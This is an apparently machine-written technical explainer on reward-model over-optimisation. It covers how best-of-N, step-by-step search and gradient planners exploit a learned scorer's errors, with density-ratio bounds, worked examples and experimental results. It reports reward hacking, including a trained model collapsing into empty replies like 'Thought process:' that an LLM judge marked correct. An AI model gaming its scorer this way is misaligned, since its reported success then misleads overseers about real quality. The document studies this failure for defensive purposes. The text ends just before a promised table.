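# Reward-model over-optimisation when a planner searches beyond the actions its proposer samples, and when the planner should abstain

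## Proposer, scorer and planner: how the failure arises

Reward-model over-optimisation is a failure of systems that choose actions by maximising a learned estimate of quality. Searching harder for a high estimate yields better actions up to a point, after which the estimate keeps rising while the actual quality falls. This happens in language models, where engineers also call it reward hacking or reward gaming, and in robots that plan with learned value functions, where they usually describe it as value overestimation. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, class it as a form of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

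The proposer, π_ref, generates candidate actions. It is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action in a given situation. For example, it can be a base language model, in which case a whole written answer counts as a single action. The scorer, r̂, is a learned model that rates actions. Its rating is meant to estimate the true reward, r*, which nobody can easily observe. The planner is the search procedure that selects or builds an action to raise the scorer's rating. Over-optimisation occurs when a stronger search raises r̂ but lowers r*.

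### A language model and a robot arm

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how useful 113 reward models are in best-of-N sampling, which draws N candidates from a proposer and returns the one with the highest score. An open language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from tests of mathematics, coding, factual recall and instruction-following, and a reward model scored them. The planner here only sorts the answers by score, so it can never return one that the proposer did not write, and raising N is the only way to search harder.

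A program can often check a sum or a piece of code, which makes a learned scorer unnecessary. Open-ended requests cannot be checked this way, so *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) still uses learned preference models as its main reward for them.

Robot controllers search further. Feng, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World*, ran an early version on a real xArm, a jointed arm with a gripper that works from camera images. One learned network compresses the image into a short internal state z. Another predicts the next state after an action a. A policy suggests actions, and that is the proposer. The scorer has two pieces, a predictor R of immediate reward and a value function Q that estimates everything after the planning horizon h. The rating of an action sequence is their sum along an imagined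 future:

score = R(z₀, a₀) + γ·R(z₁, a₁) + … + γ^(h−1)·R(z_(h−1), a_(h−1)) + γ^h·Q(z_h, a_h)

where γ, a number a little below 1, discounts later rewards. The planner draws many action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, shifts the distribution towards the high scorers and repeats. Only a fraction of the sequences comes from the policy, so the winning sequence need not resemble anything the policy would have suggested.

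A newer planner, *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026), takes only five action sequences from the policy and improves each by gradient ascent. It computes how the predicted return changes with each action, then adjusts the actions to raise that return. This takes 15 evaluations of the learned model per time step, compared with 9,216 for the sampling planner it replaces. The number of candidates is therefore a poor measure of search strength, because gradient ascent moves each candidate directly towards a higher predicted return, whether or not the actual return also rises.

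### What training fixes and what it leaves free

A reward model usually learns from preference pairs. For a prompt x, a person or an automated judge compares two answers and marks one as chosen, y⁺, and one as rejected, y⁻. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that y⁺ wins. Training then minimises the average negative logarithm of that probability over the dataset:

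L(r̂) = −E[ log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) ) ],  with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

If the chosen answer scores 1 point more than the rejected one, the model gives it a 73% chance of winning and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. With a 3-point margin, the chance rises to 95% and the pair adds only 0.05. If the rejected answer scores 1 point more, the pair adds 1.31. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, describes this method as logistic regression on reward differences.

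An answer that appears in no pair does not affect the loss. Two scorers that agree on the answers in the data have the same loss, even if one rates this answer 0 and the other rates it 100. A neural network still gives such an answer a score, because all its scores depend on the same parameters and patterns from the training pairs carry over. This usually works for answers close to the data. Further out, nothing in the data corrects a mistake, and *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the reward underdetermined there.

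Reward models can learn the wrong kind of pattern. They pick up surface cues, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) stresses that these cues do predict the chosen answer within the training distribution. For example, if careful writers also tend to use neat headings, a scorer that rewards headings will look accurate on the data, but a planner can add headings to answers that were not written carefully.

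Value functions have the same weakness for a different reason. They are trained on recorded situations and actions, and the target for Q is the reward received plus Q's own discounted estimate for the next step. If the next action is missing from the record, any error in that estimate becomes part of the training target for the current step. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how planning adds a further mismatch in controllers trained on a fixed dataset, because the planner's actions can follow a different distribution from the recorded ones and the value function can rate them too highly. Actions unlike the scorer's training data are called out-of-distribution.

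### A worked example

Theorists commonly measure a scorer's quality by its average error on the proposer's own samples. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the mean of (r̂ − r*)² over answers drawn from π_ref. This average can be small even when a rare type of answer gets a very inaccurate score.

Of the proposer's answers, 49.5% are worth 0.4 and 49.5% are worth 0.8, and the scorer rates both kinds correctly. The remaining 1% are odd answers, worth 0 but scored 1. The scorer is still very good by two measures. Its mean squared error is 0.01 × 1² = 0.01, and it misranks only about 2% of random pairs, since it makes a mistake only when exactly one of the two answers is odd, which has probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99.

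Best-of-N returns an odd answer whenever the N draws include one, because 1 beats 0.8. The chance that they include none is 0.99^N. The chance that all N draws are worth 0.4 is 0.495^N. The planner therefore returns an answer worth 0.8 with probability 0.99^N − 0.495^N, and the expected true reward is

0.8 × (0.99^N − 0.495^N) + 0.4 × 0.495^N = 0.8 × 0.99^N − 0.4 × 0.495^N

At N = 5 this is 0.8 × 0.951 − 0.4 × 0.030 = 0.749, the highest value it ever takes.

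| N | Chance of returning an odd answer | Expected score | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.604 | 0.594 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.798 | 0.749 |
| 30 | 26.0% | 0.852 | 0.592 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.927 | 0.293 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.999 | 0.005 |

The early gain comes from avoiding the 0.4 answers, and it is nearly complete after five draws, when the chance of having seen nothing better than 0.4 is only 3%. Further draws mostly add more chances of an odd answer. From N = 30 onwards the planner does worse than a single unranked draw, even though the score column continues to improve steadily.

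A planner that can build any answer can pick an odd one directly, without the proposer having sampled it. Because the planner maximises the score, it picks an odd answer that scores 1 but has a true value of 0. Making the odd answers rarer hardly helps. If they made up one in a billion of the proposer's samples, best-of-N would need about 700 million draws for an even chance of finding one, while the unrestricted planner would still pick one on its first attempt.

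Both parts of this simplified example have occurred in experiments. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and found that as N grew, accuracy rose at first and then declined while the score was still high. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report odd answers in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a language model by reinforcement learning, which counts as a planner here because it keeps raising the probability of high-scoring answers. The scorer was another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compared each reply with a reference solution. The training collapsed into replies such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and the scorer kept marking them correct. In a later test on one benchmark, it accepted a bare "Thought process:" 67% of the time.

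The cartoon also illustrates two quantities that are central to much of the theory. The density ratio is how many times more likely an action is under the planner than under the proposer. For odd answers it is 4.9 at N = 5, about 63 at N = 100, and 100 if the planner always returns one. Coverage is how well the proposer's samples include the actions of a good comparison policy. Huang and colleagues measure it by that policy's average density ratio, where a lower ratio means better coverage. A policy that always gave one of the 0.8 answers would have a ratio of 1/0.495, or about 2, and a handful of draws is enough to match it. If the proposer almost never wrote the good answer, the planner would need far more draws to find it, and those draws would include many more odd answers.

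### Three sets that are easy to confuse

The support of a distribution is the set of actions to which it gives positive probability. Language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so in practice support means the actions with non-negligible probability. The proposer's support is the set of actions π_ref might plausibly generate, and the support of the scorer's training data is the set of actions the scorer was trained on. The reliable region is the set of actions on which the scorer's error stays within a stated bound. With a bound of 0.1, the reliable region in the worked example contains the answers worth 0.4 and 0.8 but excludes the odd answers, although these are in the proposer's support.

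Discussions of "staying in distribution" often treat the scorer as if it had learned from the proposer's own output, which is only sometimes true. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) distinguishes the unknown source of the preference pairs, π_data, from the starting model, π_ref, and this distinction matters in practice. Malik and colleagues found that scorers built on a different base model from the proposer's, or trained on different prompts, could still rank the 16 sampled answers well, but models trained against such scorers with reinforcement learning did markedly worse.

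In robotics, the scorer can be unreliable even on actions that are typical of the proposer. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, studied TD-MPC2, a widely used controller of the type described above. Because its planner drives the robot, the training data record the planner's actions and under-represent the proposer's. The value function's estimates for the proposer's behaviour exceeded the measured returns by 15% in a simple simulated balancing task and by 2,159% for a simulated humanoid learning to run. Merely keeping the planner near the proposer would therefore give little protection in this setting.

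Nor does the training data's support coincide with the reliable region. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, sorted a language model's answers by whether every word-piece in them was possible under a model of the scorer's training data. They then checked the scorer's preferences against a more powerful "gold" reward model, the usual laboratory stand-in for r*. The scorer agreed with it on 75.91% of pairs when the answers were supported and on 58.10% when they were not. Support clearly matters. Yet the scorer was wrong on about a quarter of the supported pairs, and it still beat a coin toss on the unsupported ones. (The gold model is itself a learned model, so these figures carry some error of their own.)

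Even a familiar action can reach the scorer in an unfamiliar form. *DreamAvoid* (2026), a robot system, rates candidate movements from generated video of their likely results. This video may contain blur and artefacts that real footage lacks, so *DreamAvoid* trains its value model on both kinds of video.

### Wrong estimate or wrong objective

A wrongly specified objective is a different fault. Suppose a developer decides to reward answers for length, and the scorer measures length without error. The planner will return very long answers, and more training data will not help, because the scorer already measures what the developer specified. In the worked example, the intended reward may be perfect, but its learned estimate is wrong on 1% of the answers. Checking the planner's final choice against the intended reward would distinguish the two faults, because the check would reject the odd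 answer and approve the long one. The judge that accepted "Solution" has the same fault as the scorer in the worked example. Whether a reply matches the reference was a sound criterion, but the judge applied it badly.

In practice, such checks are impractical to run on every candidate, which is why the scorer exists, and a planner that plans entirely inside a learned model has no trial run in which to catch the error. The two faults can also mix. If annotators reliably prefer flattery, an accurate scorer will learn to reward it. Sriraman and Block doubt that a numerical r* exists beyond the ordering that comparisons reveal, and they judge a planner by how often its answer wins a comparison. The problem remains under this measure, because an odd answer that loses to every ordinary answer is still a bad choice, and they find that best-of-N with a large N can still select one.

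A designer who suspects that the top-rated action lies outside the reliable region has alternatives to trusting the score, including pessimism and abstention. Pessimism means rating an action by a low estimate of its value when that value is uncertain, so an odd answer whose worth might be anything from 0 to 1 would count as 0. Abstention means not acting on the scorer's ranking, and instead halting, asking or taking a fallback action that the designer already knows to be acceptable. Both require some sign other than the score that the answer is odd, since a real answer worth 1 would get the same score.

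## Why a fixed scorer misleads a stronger search

The scorer in the worked example overrated one particular kind of answer. Even a scorer whose errors average zero on every action will tend to overrate the action a planner picks. The planner looks for the highest score, which can come from high quality or from an error that raised the score. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, writing about business decisions in which analysts estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

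### The optimiser's curse

Suppose three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate is a random draw from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who takes it at face value should expect to be disappointed by that amount. Smith and Winkler put the expected disappointment at 1.03 for four options and 1.54 for ten. It continues to grow slowly, reaching about 3.2 for a thousand options.

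Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write v for true values and v̂ for estimates. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option with the highest true value. Then

v̂_i − v_i ≥ v̂_i − v_j ≥ v̂_j − v_j

The left inequality holds because no true value exceeds v_j, and the right one holds because no estimate exceeds v̂_i. The last expression averages zero because j is fixed and its estimate is unbiased. The chosen option's overestimate, v̂_i − v_i, therefore averages zero or more. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or on the errors being independent.

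The curse is weaker when the options clearly differ. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and it falls to 0.07 if they are −3, 0 and 3. The original paper gave 0.22 for the narrower spacing, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, traced to a mistake in their simulation. Shared errors also weaken the curse, because a scorer that overrates every option by the same amount leaves the ranking intact. A planner can't rely on either condition. The leading candidates late in a search may be almost equally good, so the scorer's errors determine which one ranks first. A neural network's errors do tend to be shared, but mostly among similar answers, so it can overrate a whole family of odd answers relative to the rest.

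The curse alone does not produce over-optimisation. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The winner of best-of-10 then has an average score of 2.18 and an average true reward of 1.09. For best-of-100, the averages are 3.55 and 1.77. The average score is twice the average true reward in both cases, but the true reward still rises with more samples, and the top-scoring answer remains the best choice.

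True reward falls only if the highest scores come mainly from large errors. This happens in the worked example, where answers scored 0.8 have a true reward of 0.8 and answers scored 1 have a true reward of 0.

Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. In the bell-curve case, this halves every score, which removes the disappointment and leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others, as a score for an unusual answer would be. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. The designer doesn't have these for a learned scorer far from its training data.

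### How the error grows away from the proposer

Huang and colleagues avoid the need for a full error distribution. They assume a bound on a single number, the scorer's mean squared error on the proposer's own answers:

ε² = E[ (r̂(y) − r*(y))² ],  with y drawn from π_ref

They study planners in what they call the sample-and-evaluate framework. For a given prompt, the planner draws N answers from the proposer. The only other information it receives is each answer's score and its probability under π_ref. In their analysis of best-of-N, the planners then return one of the N answers. Compute is measured by N and performance by regret, which is the expected true reward of a comparison policy π* minus that of the planner. The comparison policy can be any policy the designer wants to match. Rewards range from 0 to 1.

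A small ε guarantees accurate scores on typical proposer answers, but the planner returns answers with different frequencies. Let π be the planner's distribution over answers, w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) the density ratio, and Δ(y) = |r̂(y) − r*(y)| the size of the scorer's error. Averaging Δ under π is the same as averaging w·Δ under π_ref. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the averages of the two squares, then gives

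E_π[Δ] = E_ref[w·Δ] ≤ √E_ref[w²] · √E_ref[Δ²] = √( C(π)·ε² )

Here C(π) = E_ref[w²]. This equals the average of w under π itself, so it is the average density ratio that the previous section used to measure coverage. It is also closely related to the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

χ²(π, π_ref) = E_ref[ (w − 1)² ] = C(π) − 1

The average error under the planner is therefore at most ε·√(1 + χ²). (Huang and colleagues define the divergence with an extra factor of ½, which changes only the constants.) This bound is ε when the planner copies the proposer, since χ² is then 0, and it grows to 10ε when χ² reaches 99.

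We can check this in the worked example, where ε² is 0.01 and every quantity has an exact value. The last column uses N instead of C(π), as explained below.

| N | Actual average error | √(C(π)·ε²) | √(N·ε²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.140 | 0.224 |
| 30 | 0.260 | 0.281 | 0.548 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.636 | 1.000 |
| 500 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 2.236 |

With few draws, the inequality overstates the error, because the planner mostly moves probability from the 0.4 answers to the 0.8 answers, and the scorer rates both correctly. By N = 100, the inequality is almost exact. Cauchy-Schwarz is tight when the density ratio is largest where the error is largest, and a search for high scores can create that pattern when the large errors are overestimates.

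### The best-of-N bound

Best-of-N can return an answer only if it is among the N draws. The chance that a given answer appears is at most N times its probability under the proposer, so its density ratio is at most N. The average ratio C(π) cannot exceed the largest ratio, so the scorer's average error on the chosen answer is at most √(N·ε²).

Intuitively, the square root appears because a type of answer with probability p and error Δ adds p·Δ² to the mean squared error. If the mean squared error is 0.01, a type that makes up 10% of the proposer's output can be wrong by at most 0.32, but a type that makes up 1% can be wrong by as much as 1. With N draws, the planner regularly samples types as rare as one in N, so as N grows it reaches rarer answers, on which the same mean squared error allows larger mistakes.

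More draws also bring a benefit, because they make it more likely that a good answer is among the candidates. Huang and colleagues combine the two effects in one bound. Let C be the average density ratio of the comparison policy π*. Once N exceeds a constant multiple of C·log(1/ε),

regret ≲ C·log(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²)

where ≲ means "at most a constant multiple of". The coverage term, C·log(1/ε)/N, is the cost of having missed the answers that π* would give. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. The error term, √(N·ε²), is the cost of trusting the scorer on rare answers, and it grows without limit. The two balance when

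N ≈ ( C·log(1/ε)/ε )^(2/3),  which gives  regret ≲ ( C·ε²·log(1/ε) )^(1/3)

In the worked example, a policy that always gives an answer worth 0.8 has C ≈ 2.02. With ε = 0.1, the coverage term is 4.65/N, the error term is 0.1·√N, and the recommended N is about 13. The true optimum is N = 5, where the expected true reward is 0.749. At N = 13 it is 0.702, so following the formula would lower the reward only slightly here.

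The bound is a poor forecast of the actual loss. At N = 13 its terms add up to 0.72, while the real regret is about 0.10. The gap is unsurprising because the bound has to cover every scorer with the same ε and every comparison policy with the same C, and its constants are unspecified. Huang and colleagues also note that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a scorer's quality. The bound's shape is more useful, since it shows that the best N rises when the scorer improves and when good answers are harder to find.

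A designer also cannot easily compute that N, since it depends on ε and C for the particular prompt, and measuring ε would require the true reward. Huang and colleagues call this a serious concern in practice, because a designer who raises N may not know where the decline begins.

### Average and uniform coverage

The coverage term can fall much faster than 1/N if the comparison policy stays close to the proposer on every answer. Huang and colleagues express this condition with a second coefficient:

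C = average of π*(y)/π_ref(y), with y drawn from π*
C_∞ = largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over all answers y

C measures average coverage and C_∞ uniform coverage. If N is at least C_∞, then

regret ≲ exp(−N/C_∞) + √(N·ε²)

The chance of missing a suitable answer now falls exponentially, and the best N is around C_∞·log(1/ε). In the worked example, the policy that gives only answers worth 0.8 has the same density ratio on all of them, so C_∞ is also 2.02. The recommended N becomes 4.65, very close to the true optimum of 5. (Some of that agreement is luck, since the theorem fixes N only up to a constant.)

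The two coefficients are also equal when answers are either right or wrong and π* keeps only the right ones, in the same proportions as the proposer. In general, C_∞ can be far larger, because it is determined by the answer with the largest ratio, even if π* rarely gives that answer.

A construction in Huang and colleagues' proofs shows how far uniform coverage can exceed average coverage. The possible answers are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each answer is a quarter as likely as the one before under the proposer and half as likely under π*, so the density ratio doubles at every step. If this continues up to answer 20 and the ratio is 2²⁰ for every later answer, each of the first 20 answers adds one third to the average ratio, because the ratio doubles from one answer to the next while the probability under π* halves. All the later answers together add 1. The average coverage C is therefore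 about 7.7, and the uniform coverage C_∞ is 2²⁰, or about a million.

Language models can produce such gaps because they compute probabilities by exponentiating internal scores, so a moderate change in those scores can greatly multiply the probability of a rare answer. With C_∞ at a million, the exponential bound would require more than a million draws. At ε² = 0.01, the error term would then be 100, far above the maximum reward of 1. Only the weaker bound, based on C, is informative in this case.

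### What best-of-N cannot achieve

Huang and colleagues construct problems on which best-of-N loses about as much as the upper bound permits, so a better proof could not lower the bound by much.

One construction has three possible answers. The good answer is worth 1 and appears with probability 1/C. The bad answer appears with probability 1/(2N) and has a score of 1, but is worth 1 − √(N·ε²), or 0 if that number is negative. The third answer has the remaining probability, is worthless, and is scored correctly. The bad answer has the highest score, so best-of-N returns it whenever it is sampled, which happens at least 39% of the time. The regret is then at least a constant times √(N·ε²), up to the limit of the reward scale. The odd answers in the worked example correspond to the bad answer here, except that their probability stays at 1% as N changes.

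Drawing fewer answers does not solve the problem. In a companion construction with the same three answers, any planner that returns one of fewer than C/2 draws will often have no good answer to choose. Using the earlier construction, in which C_∞ far exceeds C, Huang and colleagues show that for every N there is a problem on which best-of-N has a regret of at least about ε^(2/3), even though C is small. When N is low, the draws contain too little information for any planner to match π*, and when N is high, best-of-N selects answers because of scoring errors. Even a designer who knew ε and C exactly could not choose an N that avoids this regret on every problem.

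### A floor for every planner

Some regret is unavoidable for any planner that has only the scores, the samples and the proposer's probabilities. Huang and colleagues prove that for any such planner, and any coverage level C* from 16 up to the highest that the proposer allows, there is a problem with

regret ≥ ¼·√(C*·ε²)

The proof uses a scorer that rates every answer 0 and covers two kinds of planner. If the planner moves far from the proposer, the true reward may be low on exactly the answers it gives most often, in which case the proposer would have done better. If the planner stays close, the true reward may be high on answers it rarely gives, in which case a policy further from the proposer would have done better. Both true rewards are compatible with the same scorer and ε, so the planner has no information that distinguishes them.

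In a variant of the worked example, 1% of the answers again score 1, but they may be either real successes worth 1 or worthless. The scorer's mean squared error is 0 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so a designer who knows only that the error is at most 0.01 cannot rule out either. If the planner returns one of these answers with probability p and an answer worth 0.8 otherwise, its regret is 0.2·(1 − p) when the high scores are right and 0.8·p when they are wrong. The worst-case regret is lowest at p = 0.2, where it is 0.16 in both cases. Drawing more samples would not reduce this regret, because the samples, scores and probabilities are identical in the two cases.

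The floor falls in proportion to ε, while the best guarantee for best-of-N falls only as ε^(2/3). At ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, the floor is 0.001 and the best-of-N guarantee is 0.01. The ratio between the two grows as scorers improve. Huang and colleagues prove that a planner with a chi-squared penalty can reach the floor, up to a constant. Any algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/ε draws to do so.

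### How far different planners move from the proposer

Best-of-N returns only answers that the proposer samples, and it makes no answer more than N times as likely as it was under the proposer. This limits how far the search can go, even with a terrible scorer, because the N-fold bound doesn't depend on the scorer.

Searching step by step weakens this limit. Suppose a planner builds an answer in T steps, at each step drawing K continuations from the proposer and keeping the one with the highest score. Huang and colleagues' ratio argument applies to each step, given what the planner has written so far, so each step can make the chosen continuation up to K times as likely as it was under the proposer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, so its density ratio can reach K^T. With K = 8 and T = 10, the ratio can reach 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion.

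The planner generates only 80 continuations to get there. Each is about a tenth of an answer, so the planner generates about as much text as best-of-8 with whole answers, where the ratio stops at 8. If we measured search strength by the amount of text sampled, the two searches would appear equally strong.

The density ratio comes near its ceiling of K^T only for an answer that combines a rare, top-scoring continuation at every step. The average ratio is lower. If ties between scores are negligible, the average for best-of-K at one step is K²/(2K − 1), which is 4.27 for K = 8. Over ten steps, these averages multiply to about 2 million.

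| Planner | Text generated | Largest density ratio | Error bound √(ratio·ε²) at ε² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 whole answers | 8 answers | 8 | 0.28 |
| Best of 8 continuations at each of 10 steps | about 8 answers | 1.07 billion | 3,277 |
| Direct optimisation over actions | varies | no limit | none |

An error bound of 3,277 is uninformative when rewards range from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would require the scorer's mean squared error to be about 10⁻¹¹. The average ratio of 2 million gives a bound of about 141, which is also uninformative. These bounds don't prove that step-by-step search fails. The actual error may be small if the scorer's mistakes don't line up from one step to the next, but the scorer's average error on the proposer's samples doesn't guarantee this.

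Direct optimisation removes the limit. *Dream-MPC*, the gradient-based robot planner, changes the proposer's suggestions, so it can choose actions that the proposer would never sample. An action with zero probability under π_ref contributes nothing to ε². The scorer could therefore be perfect on every action the proposer can sample, with ε = 0, and still be wrong by the full range of the scale on the action the planner picks. Huang and colleagues' bounds on best-of-N do not apply to such a planner, because it returns actions that it never sampled.

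When the density ratio is unbounded, the guarantee no longer applies, but the score is not necessarily wrong. A robot's proposer usually spreads its probability over a continuous range of movements, while an optimiser returns one exact movement. The ratio is then infinite even if that movement lies in the middle of the proposer's range, where the scorer may be quite accurate. Its accuracy there depends on how smoothly the scorer and the true reward vary between training examples, which mean squared error does not measure.

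An older result does cover direct optimisation, at the price of a much stronger assumption. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, considered a planner that chooses the best policy according to a learned model of its environment, from some permitted set of policies. They showed that

loss ≤ (loss of the best permitted policy) + 2 × (largest error in the model's value for any permitted policy)

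A larger set of policies can contain a better policy, but also one that the model badly overrates. Experiments on simulated problems with ten states and two actions reproduced an earlier finding that a planner did best when it looked less far ahead than the real task required. The best planning distance grew as the model received more data.

The error part of Arumugam and colleagues' bound is a worst case over every permitted policy, whereas ε² is an average over what the proposer does. They can limit that worst case only by assuming that the data contain n samples of every action in every state. Robot recordings seldom meet this condition, because they cluster around movements somebody has already tried. An optimiser that searches all possible movements can then choose a policy whose value depends on states and actions with no samples.

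## What experiments show in sampling, step-by-step search and control

Testing these bounds requires the true reward, which a designer normally lacks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Later researchers have reused this design.

### Best-of-N against a gold model

Gao and colleagues used the gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, to compare 100,000 pairs of answers from a GPT-3 language model. They trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those comparisons. A planner then chose answers to maximise one small scorer's rating, and the gold model graded those answers.

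They measured the planner's distance from the proposer by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the planner. For best-of-N it equals log N − (N − 1)/N. Let d be its square root, and let the proposer's average gold score be 0. Two curves then fitted the results well:

best-of-N: gold score = d·(α − β·d)
reinforcement learning: gold score = d·(α − β·log d)

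The constants α and β depend on the scorer and the planner. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at N = 20, the gold score would not fall back to that of a single unranked draw until about N = 9,700. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then ran best-of-N up to N = 60,000, where the formula still predicted the gold score well.

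The two terms of the best-of-N formula correspond to different kinds of error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a study of pessimistic selection, proves that when true rewards are normally distributed, the maximum gain from choosing among N answers is proportional to the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. That expected maximum is 1.30 times d at N = 10 and 1.33 times d at N = 1,000, so with a perfect scorer the gain would rise almost linearly with d. Independent, normally distributed errors would make the line less steep, as in the bell-curve example of the previous section, but would not bend it downwards.

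The −β·d² term must have another cause. Gao and colleagues expect that the search moves answers out of the scorer's training distribution, where a cue such as length no longer indicates quality. This is an interpretation of the curve's shape, since the fit does not show which answers were unfamiliar to the scorer.

Larger scorers had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than chance. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter proposer with a 6-billion-parameter one, the initial answers were better and gained less from the search, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

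Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both in improving the answers and in making them worse. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small scorer's rating rather than KL divergence, the two planners looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. They concluded that KL divergence cannot be used to compare the strength of different planners. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

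The weak point of the design is the gold model, a reward model of the same family as the scorers, which may therefore share some of their mistakes. Human judges might notice a decline sooner. The design also leaves out any gap between what people mark as better and what they want.

### Newer tests of best-of-N

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with open models. Their proposer was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and their gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained 44-million-parameter scorers on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, some with 25% label noise to imitate annotators who disagree. Each scorer then rated 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The rise and fall appeared again, and the peak N varied between scorers. These scorers are far smaller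 than the ones companies use, so the experiment confirms that the decline happens but doesn't show how common it is today.

In a second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues controlled the error directly. They took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the score equal to the true reward except at the very top, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. Even when only the top 5% of answers were reversed, plain best-of-N did clearly worse than a softer planner, which picks among the samples at random but is more likely to pick those with higher scores. From about N = 50, the softer planner got roughly 10% more true reward. However, they had tuned the softer planner using the true reward, which a designer could do only on a sample that somebody had graded.

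*Whether or Where?* explains why such a small part of the score range matters so much. *Whether or Where?* (2026) replaces each score by its quantile u, the share of the proposer's answers that score lower. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at that quantile. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then

V_N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

As N grows, the weight N·u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1, and the effect of one more draw depends mainly on Q near the quantile 1 − 1/N. At N = 100 that is the top 1% of scores, so a scorer can rank the other 99% perfectly and still make the next draw harmful. With one large pool of scored and graded answers, the formula can also be used to estimate V_N for every N up to the size of the pool without running the planner again.

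Khalaf and colleagues claim a theorem that this curve turns at most once, so as N grows the true reward rises, falls, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They state it for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose that in the worked example from the first section, one answer in 100,000 is excellent, with a true reward of 1 and a higher score than the odd answers. The expected true reward is then 0.75 at N = 5, about 0.01 at N = 500 and 0.63 at N = 100,000, so the curve turns twice. A designer who has found one peak therefore cannot assume it is the only one, though few would draw 100,000 samples to look for another.

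For problems with a right answer, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models best-of-N as a competition between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. If scores are normally distributed, over-optimisation can occur when the scores of incorrect answers vary widely. Suppose half the answers are correct, with an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Then 67% of answers that score 2 are correct, but only 1.5% of answers that score 5 are. Although this scorer rates correct answers higher on average, a large enough search will almost always select a wrong one. The paper's experiments matched the predicted patterns, including the decline in accuracy with more sampling. Its analysis of when to stop sampling is less settled for scorers that rate incorrect answers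 higher on average.

### Beam search guided by a verifier

A step-by-step planner uses the scorer throughout the search, whereas best-of-N uses it only on finished answers. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied beam search, which develops several partial solutions at once. At each step the proposer writes K candidate continuations, the scorer ranks the resulting partial solutions, and the planner keeps the b highest-ranked. The proposer then writes K/b new continuations for each one kept. The search ends with b complete solutions.

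Yu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter language models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, as proposers on problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set that runs from Level 1 to Level 5. They compared two kinds of verifier as scorers. An outcome verifier estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the correct answer, and a process verifier estimates whether its steps are correct. The alternative to search was repeated sampling, in which the proposer writes b complete solutions without a verifier.

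Yu and colleagues measured the share of problems for which at least one of the b solutions was correct. They call this coverage, but it is unrelated to the density-ratio coverage in the theory, so it is called the solve rate here. The table gives beam search's solve rate minus repeated sampling's, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath with K/b fixed at 8.

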